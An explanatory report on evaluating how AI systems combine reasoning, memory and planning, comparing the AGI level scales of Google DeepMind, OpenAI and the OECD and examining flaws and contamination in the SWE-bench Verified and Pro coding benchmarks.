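# Measuring how well AI systems combine reasoning, memory and planning

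## What it means to combine reasoning, memory and planning

Researchers usually test an AI system's reasoning, memory and planning separately, using a benchmark for each. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many ordinary jobs need all three abilities at once, and a system that scores well on all three benchmarks may still be unable to do those jobs.

Suppose a user mentions to an AI assistant in April, while booking something else, that a knee operation has left her unable to manage stairs. Six weeks later, the assistant books her a four-day trip to Lisbon, with a morning flight, a hotel, dinner with a colleague on the first evening and a museum ticket for the next day. Then the airline cancels the flight, and she writes, "My flight's gone, please sort it out." The only seat left that day is on a flight that lands at 21:40, and the hotel's reception closes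 at 22:00. The assistant needs memory to find the remark about stairs, which her message doesn't mention. It needs reasoning to work out that the late landing rules out both the dinner and the hotel check-in. It needs planning to find another hotel for the first night and get her from there to the museum, without changing the bookings that still work.

The same assistant could pass a separate test of each ability. It could recall what she said about stairs when asked, spot both conflicts when given a page with the landing time, the reception hours and the dinner booking, and turn a blank calendar and a list of requirements into a good itinerary. It could still book her a third-floor room with no lift, because the cancelled flight, unlike the test question, doesn't direct it to her remark about stairs. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) complains that most memory tests ask for the stored fact outright,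 whereas an agent (a model that runs in a loop, acting through software tools and reading the results) has to infer from an incomplete request that there is something to look up.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a harder version of the Lisbon trip. It turns 45 single-traveller itineraries into 270 group trips, which five to eight more people join one after another. The newcomers' requests refer back to earlier plans, for instance by asking for a hotel rated at least two levels above another traveller's. The agents tested do almost perfectly on existing tests of recall from long conversations, but all 13 set-ups had a success rate of zero on the group trips. This is partly because a trip counted only if the final plan satisfied everyone. With partial credit for each constraint met, the average score was 0.38 and the best 0.62. The models also date from 2025, and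 most runs used one small OpenAI model, so the zeros are weak evidence about the best current systems. Still, lost information cannot be the whole explanation, because four of the 13 set-ups placed the full history of earlier sessions in the prompt and also scored zero.

### Testing the three apart

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, gives short definitions that are suitable for testing. It defines memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time, reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences, and planning as the ability to formulate a sequence of future actions that achieves a goal.

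Each definition suggests a component test, which requires one capability and as little as possible of the others. In a memory test, the tester states a fact, presents plenty of other material, and then asks for the fact. In a reasoning test, the tester supplies every premise, so there is nothing to recall. In a planning test, the tester supplies the starting state, the available actions and the goal, and asks for an order of steps. No test isolates its capability completely, and planning is the hardest to isolate because checking whether a step is possible requires inference. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) places planning in an upper, "integrative" layer of its taxonomy for a similar reason, that planning typically draws on several more basic capabilities. A low planning score is therefore ambiguous unless those capabilities have also been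 tested.

Memory can be divided further into working memory, which holds and manipulates information during a task, long-term storage, which keeps information after the session ends, and retrieval, which brings it back. In a system built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text, working memory corresponds roughly to the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. Storage is often a database or a file of notes outside the model, and retrieval is a search that copies some of its contents into the window. In the trip example, the assistant stored information in April. After the cancellation, it has to retrieve that information and then keep the stairs, the landing time and the reception hours in working memory while it compares hotels.

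The taxonomies differ on where working memory belongs. Fang and colleagues list it as a kind of memory. Burnell and colleagues classify it under executive functions, the abilities that direct behaviour towards goals, because it also requires attention and sometimes reasoning. So the same test result can raise a system's memory score under the first scheme but not under the second.

Memory can also fail at other stages besides retrieval. *WorldMemArena* (2026) splits memory into writing, maintenance, retrieval and use, so that an evaluator can locate a failure. Maintenance matters if the user's knee has healed by May and she has said so, because the system must then update what it remembers. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) penalised systems for relying on obsolete memories and found large drops in score across all the models and memory agents it tested, enough to change the ranking of the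 agents. *WorldLines* (2026) tested the use of memory in household planning tasks that averaged 7.6 actions and 3.1 remembered facts about the state of the house. Some memory systems retrieved useful context but were less reliable at turning it into explicit constraints on the plan. This result is tentative because there were only 21 planning tasks, but the same failure would put the user on the third floor.

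Making a plan and revising one are different tasks as well. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both for travel. Let *q* be the traveller's request and *K* the current state of flights, hotels and attractions. Making a plan means finding any itinerary in *F(q, K)*, the set of itineraries that meet every constraint. Revision starts from a changed state *K′* and an itinerary *P* that the traveller has already accepted. The ideal revision is the itinerary *X* in *F(q, K′)* with the smallest *d(P, X)*, the number of changed arrangements. If *F(q, K′)* is empty, the right output is a statement that no valid trip exists.

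The experiment compared several methods on 500 trips, each with one disruption. Of these, 375 could be repaired and 125 could not. The best full replanner, which used a language model to read the request and a constraint solver to build a new trip, handled 97.0% correctly. A repair method that reused the structure of the old plan, without a language model, handled 96.8%, a difference of one trip. But the replanner averaged 6.6 changes per successful repair and kept 65% of the original arrangements, while the repair method made one change and kept 93%. This difference is unsurprising, since the replanner wasn't designed to preserve the original plan, but it shows that success rate alone cannot distinguish a system that revises a plan from one that replaces it.

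Revision can also happen during a run. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) ties planning to the ability to change strategy after feedback. An agent that repeats the same failed booking request lacks this ability, even if its original plan was excellent.

### Breadth, balance and integration

Three properties of a whole system are easy to confuse. Breadth is how many kinds of capability it has. Balance is how even its scores are across them, so that none is very low. Integration is how well it uses several capabilities together in one task, given how well it performs each alone. A joint task, such as the Lisbon trip, requires two or more named capabilities.

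The three systems below are invented. In this example, evaluators test ten kinds of capability, and systems B and C score at least 85% on the seven that the table leaves out.

| System | Kinds of capability | Reasoning / memory / planning alone | Product of the three | Joint tasks solved | Weak on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 10 | 85% / 85% / 85% | 61% | 60% | Breadth |
| B | 10 of 10 | 95% / 35% / 92% | 31% | 30% | Balance |
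| C | 10 of 10 | 85% / 85% / 85% | 61% | 25% | Integration |

The product is a rough estimate of how often all three parts should succeed together. It assumes that failures in one part are independent of failures in the others, which may not be true. Still, it shows why the definition needs the phrase "given how well it performs each alone". B and C solve about the same share of joint tasks, but B does as well as its poor memory allows and would probably improve with a better one. C already has a good memory, so improving it further would help little.

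Researchers have measured something close to integration for pairs and chains of reasoning steps by looking at cases where a model solves every step alone but fails the combined problem. They call this the compositionality gap. *AgentCoMa* (2025) combined one commonsense step with one arithmetic step. Models got 51% of the combined questions right, with an average gap of 29%, while non-experts solved the combined questions about as often as they solved both steps separately. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the others. On the tasks in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), however, the gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. *AgentCoMa* mixes two different kinds of step, which may explain the disagreement. Newer models have long since replaced those tested in both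 papers.

A gap between performance on the parts and on the whole can also come from the test itself. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) classified 33–48% of families of maths problems, depending on the model, as having every step solved but the whole failed. A review then attributed 22–29% of those cases to grading and format errors, which left 24–37% of all families. Some of the remaining cases came from lists that had left out a bridging step, so the model had never shown that it could do every part. The trip example has the same problem, because nobody tested whether the assistant notices that it should search its notes. That ability could be called a missing component or integration itself. The second seems closer to what people mean by integration, but an evaluator has to choose before seeing the results.

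### What an operational criterion needs

An operational criterion is a rule that ties a concept to a measurement and a threshold, so that two evaluators would reach the same verdict. It needs a construct, a task, a score, a comparison group, a threshold and a statement of uncertainty. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly.

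In the trip example, the construct might be using an old preference to revise a plan. The task is a set of 200 cancelled trips, each with a relevant preference that the user stated once, in an earlier session. The score is the share of trips where the new itinerary is valid, respects the preference and keeps the bookings that still work. The evaluator gives the same trips to a group of adults and sets the threshold at their median score. If the system succeeds on 70% of the trips, sampling error alone is about six points either way, so a human median of 66% would not support a claim that the system does better.

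Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several checks, including whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability and whether scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities and only with those. If scores on the 200 trips tracked arithmetic scores as closely as they tracked scores on other tests of using old preferences, the trips would probably be measuring something more general. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that the evaluator needs a theory of the construct and of its relations to other constructs. This matters especially for integration, which is defined by its relation to the component capabilities. A joint score published without the component scores is therefore not yet a measurement of integration.

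The human baseline is the set of scores that a comparison group, whose makeup is described, gets on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the AI system. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system.

A model's tools are part of its harness, the software that also supplies its memory and instructions during a test. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for the harness's help to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people use. The harness can raise or lower scores, so a memory score is nearly impossible to interpret without a description of it. When He and colleagues replaced the full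 history with a keyword search over past sessions, the success rate of their small OpenAI model rose from 0.06 to 0.28 on web searches that build on one another. On linked shopping tasks, the share of steps completed fell from 0.58 to between 0.27 and 0.50 with dedicated memory software.

### Why it matters for claims about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most definitions describe a system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualifies as AGI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Other specialists disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Such a dispute cannot be settled without an operational criterion,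 even if both sides accept one of the published scales of AGI levels. Flaws in many benchmarks further weaken the available scores as evidence. System C in the table would look general if its results were listed separately.

Researchers mostly study reasoning, memory and planning separately. Fang and colleagues screened 31,505 papers from four large AI conferences between 2023 and 2025 and sorted the 15,934 that concerned language models by the capabilities they studied directly. Reasoning was a central subject in 3,388 papers, planning and decision-making in 2,149 and memory in 916. Reasoning and planning appeared together in 698 papers, or 4.4% of those on language models, about one and a half times as many as would be expected if the subjects were independent. Memory and reasoning appeared together in 230, or 1.4%, only slightly more than expected by chance. Memory and planning appeared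 together in at most 230, since they are not among the eight most common pairs. The mapping doesn't count papers that studied all three, but these can make up at most 1.4%, because each would also count as a paper on memory and reasoning.

A paper counted as studying both memory and reasoning may well test them separately, so the share that tests the combination is probably lower. However, the mapping leaves out other venues and everything from 2026, when several of the benchmarks above appeared. Language models labelled the papers, and two human experts who checked a sample of 50 agreed well but not perfectly (a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). Of the 916 memory papers, 633 dealt with working memory and 377 with episodic memory, which is the recall of particular past events. Episodic memory is the kind needed to recall a remark about stairs in April.

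## Scales of AGI levels from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the OECD

People who claim that a system is AGI usually don't say how well it performs, or on how much of human work. A scale of levels is meant to supply both by replacing a single threshold with named stages, each with its own condition. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have each created one. None of these scales measures integration separately, but the conditions for a level might still require it. The question for each scale is whether a system like C in the earlier table, which is good at reasoning, memory and planning separately but poor at tasks that need all three, could still reach a high level.

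### The principles behind "Levels of AGI"

In the Google DeepMind position paper "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examined nine earlier definitions and tests of AGI and drew six principles from them.

"Levels of AGI" sets out several principles for defining AGI, and the one that most influences measurement is to judge capabilities rather than processes. The reasons are mostly practical. The paper treats Alan Turing's question of whether machines can think as separate from what a machine can do, which is much easier to measure and matters more for its effects. The philosopher John Searle described "strong AI" as a computer that really has a mind, but researchers have no agreed method of detecting consciousness in a machine, so nobody could apply a definition that required it. Mark Gubrud's 1997 article, the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence",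 called for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. However, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, succeed without learning the way people do, which suggests that AGI doesn't have to resemble a brain. The paper allows that later definitions could include processes if interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a network, produces good measures of them.

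None of this rules out measuring integration. Joint tasks and component tests both measure what a system does, so an evaluator can find C's shortfall without a theory of how C works internally, though explaining the shortfall would require one.

The other five principles concern what to measure:

- Performance as well as generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 already were AGI, because they could do such a wide range of things. Morris and colleagues agree that range is crucial, but they don't give full credit for code or mathematics that a model often gets wrong.
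- Cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Metacognition here includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and the authors treat it as a prerequisite. Physical skills make a system more general, but AGI doesn't require them.
- Potential rather than deployment. A system that could replace workers counts even if the law keeps it out of workplaces.
- Ecological validity, which means that the tasks resemble things people do and value, even where those are harder to score automatically.
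- The path rather than a single endpoint. The model here is the scale of driving automation, which lets regulators discuss a car that drives itself only on motorways without first agreeing on what a "self-driving car" is.

### The grid of performance and generality

The levels form a grid with six values for performance, including a Level 0 for software without AI, and two for generality (narrow and general).

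| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Human-in-the-loop computing, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; leading LLMs on short essays and simple code | None |
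| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

Above Level 1, the percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the comparison group contains only adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general rating sets a minimum across tasks. A Competent AGI performs "at least at the 50th percentile for skilled adult humans on most cognitive tasks", and it may do much better on some of them. This is a harder standard than matching an average person, because the system is compared with translators on translation and with programmers on programming. A Competent AGI would therefore match a middling practitioner in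 most fields, which no single adult can do.

The placements in the grid date from September 2023, and Morris and colleagues call them approximate. They judged that the leading language models performed at the Competent level on a few tasks but only at the Emerging level on most, including mathematics and anything that depended on factual accuracy, so they rated the models as Emerging AGI overall. They also recommend that developers publish the mix of levels for each model to show where its abilities are unbalanced. Imbalance can matter for safety, and they worry about a system that acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning.

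The paper's 2025 revision renamed Level 4, which was previously called "Virtuoso". Copies of the grid such as the one in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) still use the old name. The revision kept the 2023 placements, so "None" in the last column is not an assessment of 2026 systems.

Morris and colleagues place older definitions of AGI at different levels. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging (Level 1) and the one that Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, at Competent (Level 2). They match OpenAI's charter definition, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, to Exceptional (Level 4). Brockman's claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI could therefore mean anything from Level 1 to Level 4, depending on whose definition he had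 in mind, and some of his critics may simply have been using a different one.

### What the grid leaves open

Morris and colleagues list the questions that a benchmark would have to answer: which tasks make up the generality criterion, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether any are compulsory. They don't propose a benchmark themselves. Burnell and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, describe the levels as a first step.

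*Levels of AGI*, the Google DeepMind paper, suggests testing language, mathematical and logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the learning of new skills. It proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. The suggestions don't include memory or planning, but they aren't presented as complete. The choice of tasks also depends on what people value, as the paper's principle of ecological validity makes explicit. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes the paper among "purportedly deflationary" accounts of AGI, which start from apparently neutral aims such as a common language for comparing models. The doubt about neutrality seems fair here, because someone has to decide whether writing a poem counts for as much as completing a tax return, and that can't be determined from percentile scores.

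The paper is inconsistent about what proportion of tasks a system must pass. To show that a system has not reached a level, an evaluator only has to find "tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform". Read literally, that standard would deny C the rating over a handful of trips like the Lisbon one. But the paper also grants the level, for practical purposes, to a system that passes "the majority" of the benchmark, including tasks that testers have added. It leaves "the number or percentage of tasks" unspecified, but suggests that the percentage would be very high, though probably below 100%, because people's abilities are also uneven and they still count as generally intelligent.

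Whether C gets the rating therefore depends on how many joint tasks the benchmark contains. Let *t* be the share of tasks that a system must pass and *s* the share that are joint tasks. A system that fails every joint task and passes everything else still reaches the level if

*s* ≤ 1 − *t*.

Morris and colleagues give 90% as an example of the kind of rule they are reluctant to adopt. Under that rule, a system could fail all 20 joint tasks in a benchmark of 200 and still pass. Under a bare majority rule, it could fail 99. Ecologically valid tasks would make this less likely, because much of the work that people value takes several abilities at once, and Morris and colleagues want the benchmark to include open-ended and interactive tasks. If half of the tasks were like the Lisbon trip, C could not meet a high threshold. So the wording permits a Competent AGI that can't do joint tasks, though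 the kind of benchmark they want might not. Making some joint tasks compulsory would be a more reliable fix, since it would work at any value of *s*. Morris and colleagues raise the idea of compulsory tasks, but their example is metacognition.

It's also unclear who the skilled adults are. The group is clear for chess, but for rearranging a cancelled trip around an old remark about stairs, it could be professional travel agents or anyone who has ever booked a flight, and their medians would probably differ a lot. The result would also change if people in the comparison group could search their old emails. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the comparison group may use tools, including AI tools, and suspect that the answer varies by task. For judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they prefer a comparison with a driver who has modern driver assistance over one with a driver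 who has none.

A system's rating also depends on whether the evaluator tests it at its best or as people typically use it. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator, is Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that get the best out of it. This gap could be large for memory. The *MemoryArena* results showed the same small model doing much better or worse depending on its memory software, so an evaluator who tested the model at its best could rate it higher than one who tested the product people use.

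The two-valued scale of generality has also drawn criticism. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality for agents, based on the breadth of tasks mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, presents these levels as a response to the choice between "narrow" and "general". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* instead fills the gap with a class of specialised generalists, and gives medical systems such as MedPrompt as early examples. Finer grades would help to separate a system that masters thirty kinds of task from one that masters three. But they would still count tasks, so they would measure breadth better without measuring how well a system combines its abilities.

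### The separate scale of autonomy

Morris and colleagues keep a second scale for autonomy, meaning how people and an AI system divide the work between them.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | AGI levels that make it likely | Some risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None | Those of the status quo |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills |
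| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | Attachment to AI personalities, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | The AI works alone | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

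The third column contains predictions from 2023. "Levels of AGI" predicts that a narrow system will need higher performance than a general one for the same level of autonomy, because general systems are uneven and may be strong at the particular task. It also stresses that the level of autonomy a system can support is not always the right one to use. In a driving test, for example, the examiner would still want the candidate to drive, even if the car could drive itself.

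In the Lisbon example, the traveller, or the company that sells the assistant, decides how much autonomy it has. At Level 2 the assistant suggests a new itinerary, and she notices the third-floor room before anyone books it. At Level 5 it books the room itself, and she finds out when she arrives. A company could give C full autonomy under this scale, so a high autonomy level is no evidence of integration, but it does make a lack of integration more harmful. One safeguard is metacognition. Morris and colleagues think that Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the system is good at skills such as knowing when to ask for help, and their idea of Level 5 includes knowing when to consult people. An assistant that had forgotten about her knee could still avoid the mistake by asking "is the third floor all right?" But it would have to suspect that there was something to ask about, which is close to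 the ability it lacked.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale is much shorter and became public through the press. According to PYMNTS, the company showed it to employees on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, citing an OpenAI spokesperson. The closest thing to an original text is an internal document that Bloomberg reproduced. The middle column below lists the document's definitions as given in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). The right column has fuller descriptions from PYMNTS's account of the Bloomberg report.

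| Stage | OpenAI's document | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | Can converse with people |
| 2: Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate |
| 3: Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4: Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Can develop innovations |
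| 5: Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same |

At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. Quartz reported that the company's leaders had devised the stages and could change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board. OpenAI confirmed in an X post on 23 July 2024 that it was developing levels and called them "a work in progress" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence*, 2024).

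Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, given that the company's founding mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. None of the five stages is called AGI. The Decoder compared the stages with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but that definition depends on how much valuable work a system does better than people, and none of the stages is defined that way. So even knowing exactly which stage GPT-6 Astra had reached wouldn't show whether Brockman was right.

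A system could reach the first two stages while failing every joint task. Conversation needs little planning, and a doctorate-level problem can come with all the necessary information on the page. For agents, it depends on which description is used. "Systems that can take actions" covers any program that can press a booking button, even if it books the wrong room. Acting for a user over several days is close to a joint task, since the agent has to remember on Wednesday what it arranged on Monday and change the plan when something falls through. But the reports include no tasks, success rate or comparison group, so two evaluators could agree on everything a system had done and still disagree about whether it was an agent in this sense.

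OpenAI's fourth stage, innovators, demands less than its high position suggests. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, surely aids invention in medicine, but it doesn't plan projects or remember them. Perhaps OpenAI meant the stages to be cumulative, so that an innovator must also be an agent, but the published definitions leave this unclear. Only the final stage seems to require integration on either reading, because it's hard to imagine a system doing the work of an organisation if it regularly failed tasks that needed memory, reasoning and planning together. The scale is therefore no help in tracking progress towards integration before that stage.

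### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025, for policymakers who need to know what AI can do but don't want to interpret test results. The indicators are still in beta. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) describes nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieval by Google Search, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

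A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the OECD's scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD would have preferred to base every rating on tests that both people and AI systems can take, but for many abilities no such tests exist. The experts used the available evidence, including competitions and analyses of single systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. The OECD dates the ratings to November 2024. The last column of the table shows the systems the experts had in mind.

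| Scale | Rating | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and solvers |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced LLMs |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs and other generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
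| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

Reasoning and planning do not have their own scales and fall mainly under problem solving. The OECD gives planning and scheduling as examples of Level 1 problem solving. The Level 2 rating is based on symbolic systems, which search through explicitly coded states and actions and beat people at well-defined jobs such as logistics planning. Language models could accept problems stated in everyday language, a Level 3 ability, but the experts found them brittle and rated them nearer Level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle.

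The ratings of 2 for problem solving and 3 for memory belong to different systems. The logistics planner has no information about the traveller's knee, and the language model that could discuss it was, in the experts' view, unreliable at solving problems. The OECD acknowledges that its ratings describe the state of the art in each field, and warns that narrow capabilities at the lower levels may be hard to combine in one general system. AI as a whole can therefore advance on all nine scales even if no single system can do a task that requires several of these capabilities together.

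The OECD's scales could also be used to rate one system at a time, in which case the system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects of the capability described at that level". In the OECD's own example, language models got a 3 for language because they had most of the other aspects, although the experts thought that they couldn't reason analytically in a well-formed way, often invented facts and didn't learn as they went. Elsewhere in the same publication, the OECD describes a rated level as one up to which AI can simulate "all aspects" of the capability, which would require a lower language rating. "Levels of AGI" contains much the same conflict between a rule that allows some failures and one that allows none.

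The experts assigned the memory scale's ratings mainly by analysing which kinds of information a system's design allows it to store, retrieve and learn. They proposed quantitative measures only for future use. This approach conflicts with Morris and colleagues' first principle. A system whose design includes long-term storage may still fail to look anything up, as the Lisbon assistant did. The scale's Level 2 examples include travel planning as a kind of information search. That describes finding a hotel with a lift reasonably well, but only once the assistant has identified a lift as a requirement.

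Among the tasks at levels the experts thought AI had reached, the one that comes closest to combining reasoning, memory and planning is on the metacognition scale. At Level 2, an assistant does a customer's weekly shopping from a list, on a limited budget. It weighs quality against price, replaces unavailable products using what it knows about the customer's preferences, and asks only when in doubt. A system that did this well would show a fair amount of integration between these abilities. However, the evidence behind the scale came largely from question benchmarks, which test whether a model can tell which information is essential, which facts are knowable and whether evidence supports a claim. A model could answer all of those questions correctly and still repeatedly buy the wrong products for the customer.

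The descriptions of the higher levels include integration. Level 4 problem solvers learn from past experience, which requires memory. At Level 5 of the memory scale, systems combine different kinds of knowledge, learning and memory, and can do work such as scientific research or arguing legal cases. The OECD suggests that Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, and it criticises Google DeepMind's "outperforms 100% of humans" as too abstract to measure. A single system that met all nine descriptions in full would be very unlikely to fail the Lisbon trip. But before the benchmark could support a claim about AGI, it would have to require that one system earn all nine ratings, and define "most aspects" so that the missing aspect could not be the ability to combine skills.

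The ratings are almost two years old and predate the agents released in 2025. The OECD promised to review those agents in the next edition and planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was receiving comments in February 2026, lists keeping the indicators current as one of the project's two priorities for the year. In June, the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed new publications but no revised ratings.

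*The OECD AI exposure measure* (May 2026) uses the indicators to calculate the gap between AI's capabilities on the nine scales and those each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that involve judgement in context, understanding other people and responsibility for complex decisions. The OECD cautions that the real effects on jobs will also depend on adoption, regulation and how firms organise work. A secretary who rebooks a cancelled trip uses memory, reasoning and planning together, but the ratings cover each scale separately and are partly based on different systems. A small gap therefore suggests that AI systems have the separate capabilities a job requires, but doesn't show that any one system can do the job.

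## What benchmark scores show about generality

Evaluators need test scores to place a system on any scale of AGI levels, and most published scores come from benchmarks. These scores can mislead because a benchmark may not measure the ability it is named after, and because even many sound benchmarks may reveal little about whether a system can combine its abilities.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

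SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies adopted in 2024 as a standard measure of how well models do software engineering on their own. Each problem comes from a public code repository where someone had reported a fault and a programmer had fixed it. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. Hidden tests check that the change removes the fault and breaks nothing else, and the problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

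SWE-bench Verified seems to test several abilities together, since the model has to understand unfamiliar code, reason from a symptom to its cause and plan a change that doesn't break anything else. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contained vague problem descriptions and tests that rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had three software experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether this was due to the models' limits or flaws in the problems. The company audited the 138 problems that o3, one of its older reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the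 138 (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One of these problems came from a repair of three faults, but its description covered only one, so models often fixed that fault and failed the tests for the other two.

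The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. Those probably contain fewer overly strict tests, because OpenAI picked the 138 from the problems that o3 tended to fail. They may well contain tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures would miss. Even 16% matters near the top of the scale, because a model that always wrote a correct fix but never guessed a hidden requirement would score about 84%, three points above the best result at the time. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them, and on this reckoning SWE-bench Verified was nearly saturated at 81%.

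Some models did suspiciously well on the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that it was added to the software in about version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose in the previous six months, although OpenAI doesn't claim that the model had seen all of them.

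The likely explanation is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the problems or their solutions. To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over 15 turns each. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini could produce the corrected code and its line numbers. OpenAI does not say how many problems were contaminated, so nobody can use the audit to correct published scores.

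Contamination is a worse problem than overly strict tests when measuring how well a model combines reasoning, memory and planning. A strict test can mark a successful solution as a failure. But if the model remembers the fix from its training data, the task becomes a test of recall, and the model gets credit for diagnosis and planning it may never have done.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed much less contamination. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents under human supervision reviewed the tasks and counted 200 broken ones, while engineers counted 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

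If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score at most 70% by solving sound ones, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents estimated that these made up 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers estimated 9.4%. On other broken tasks, models may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered them.

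### FrontierMath and the wider record

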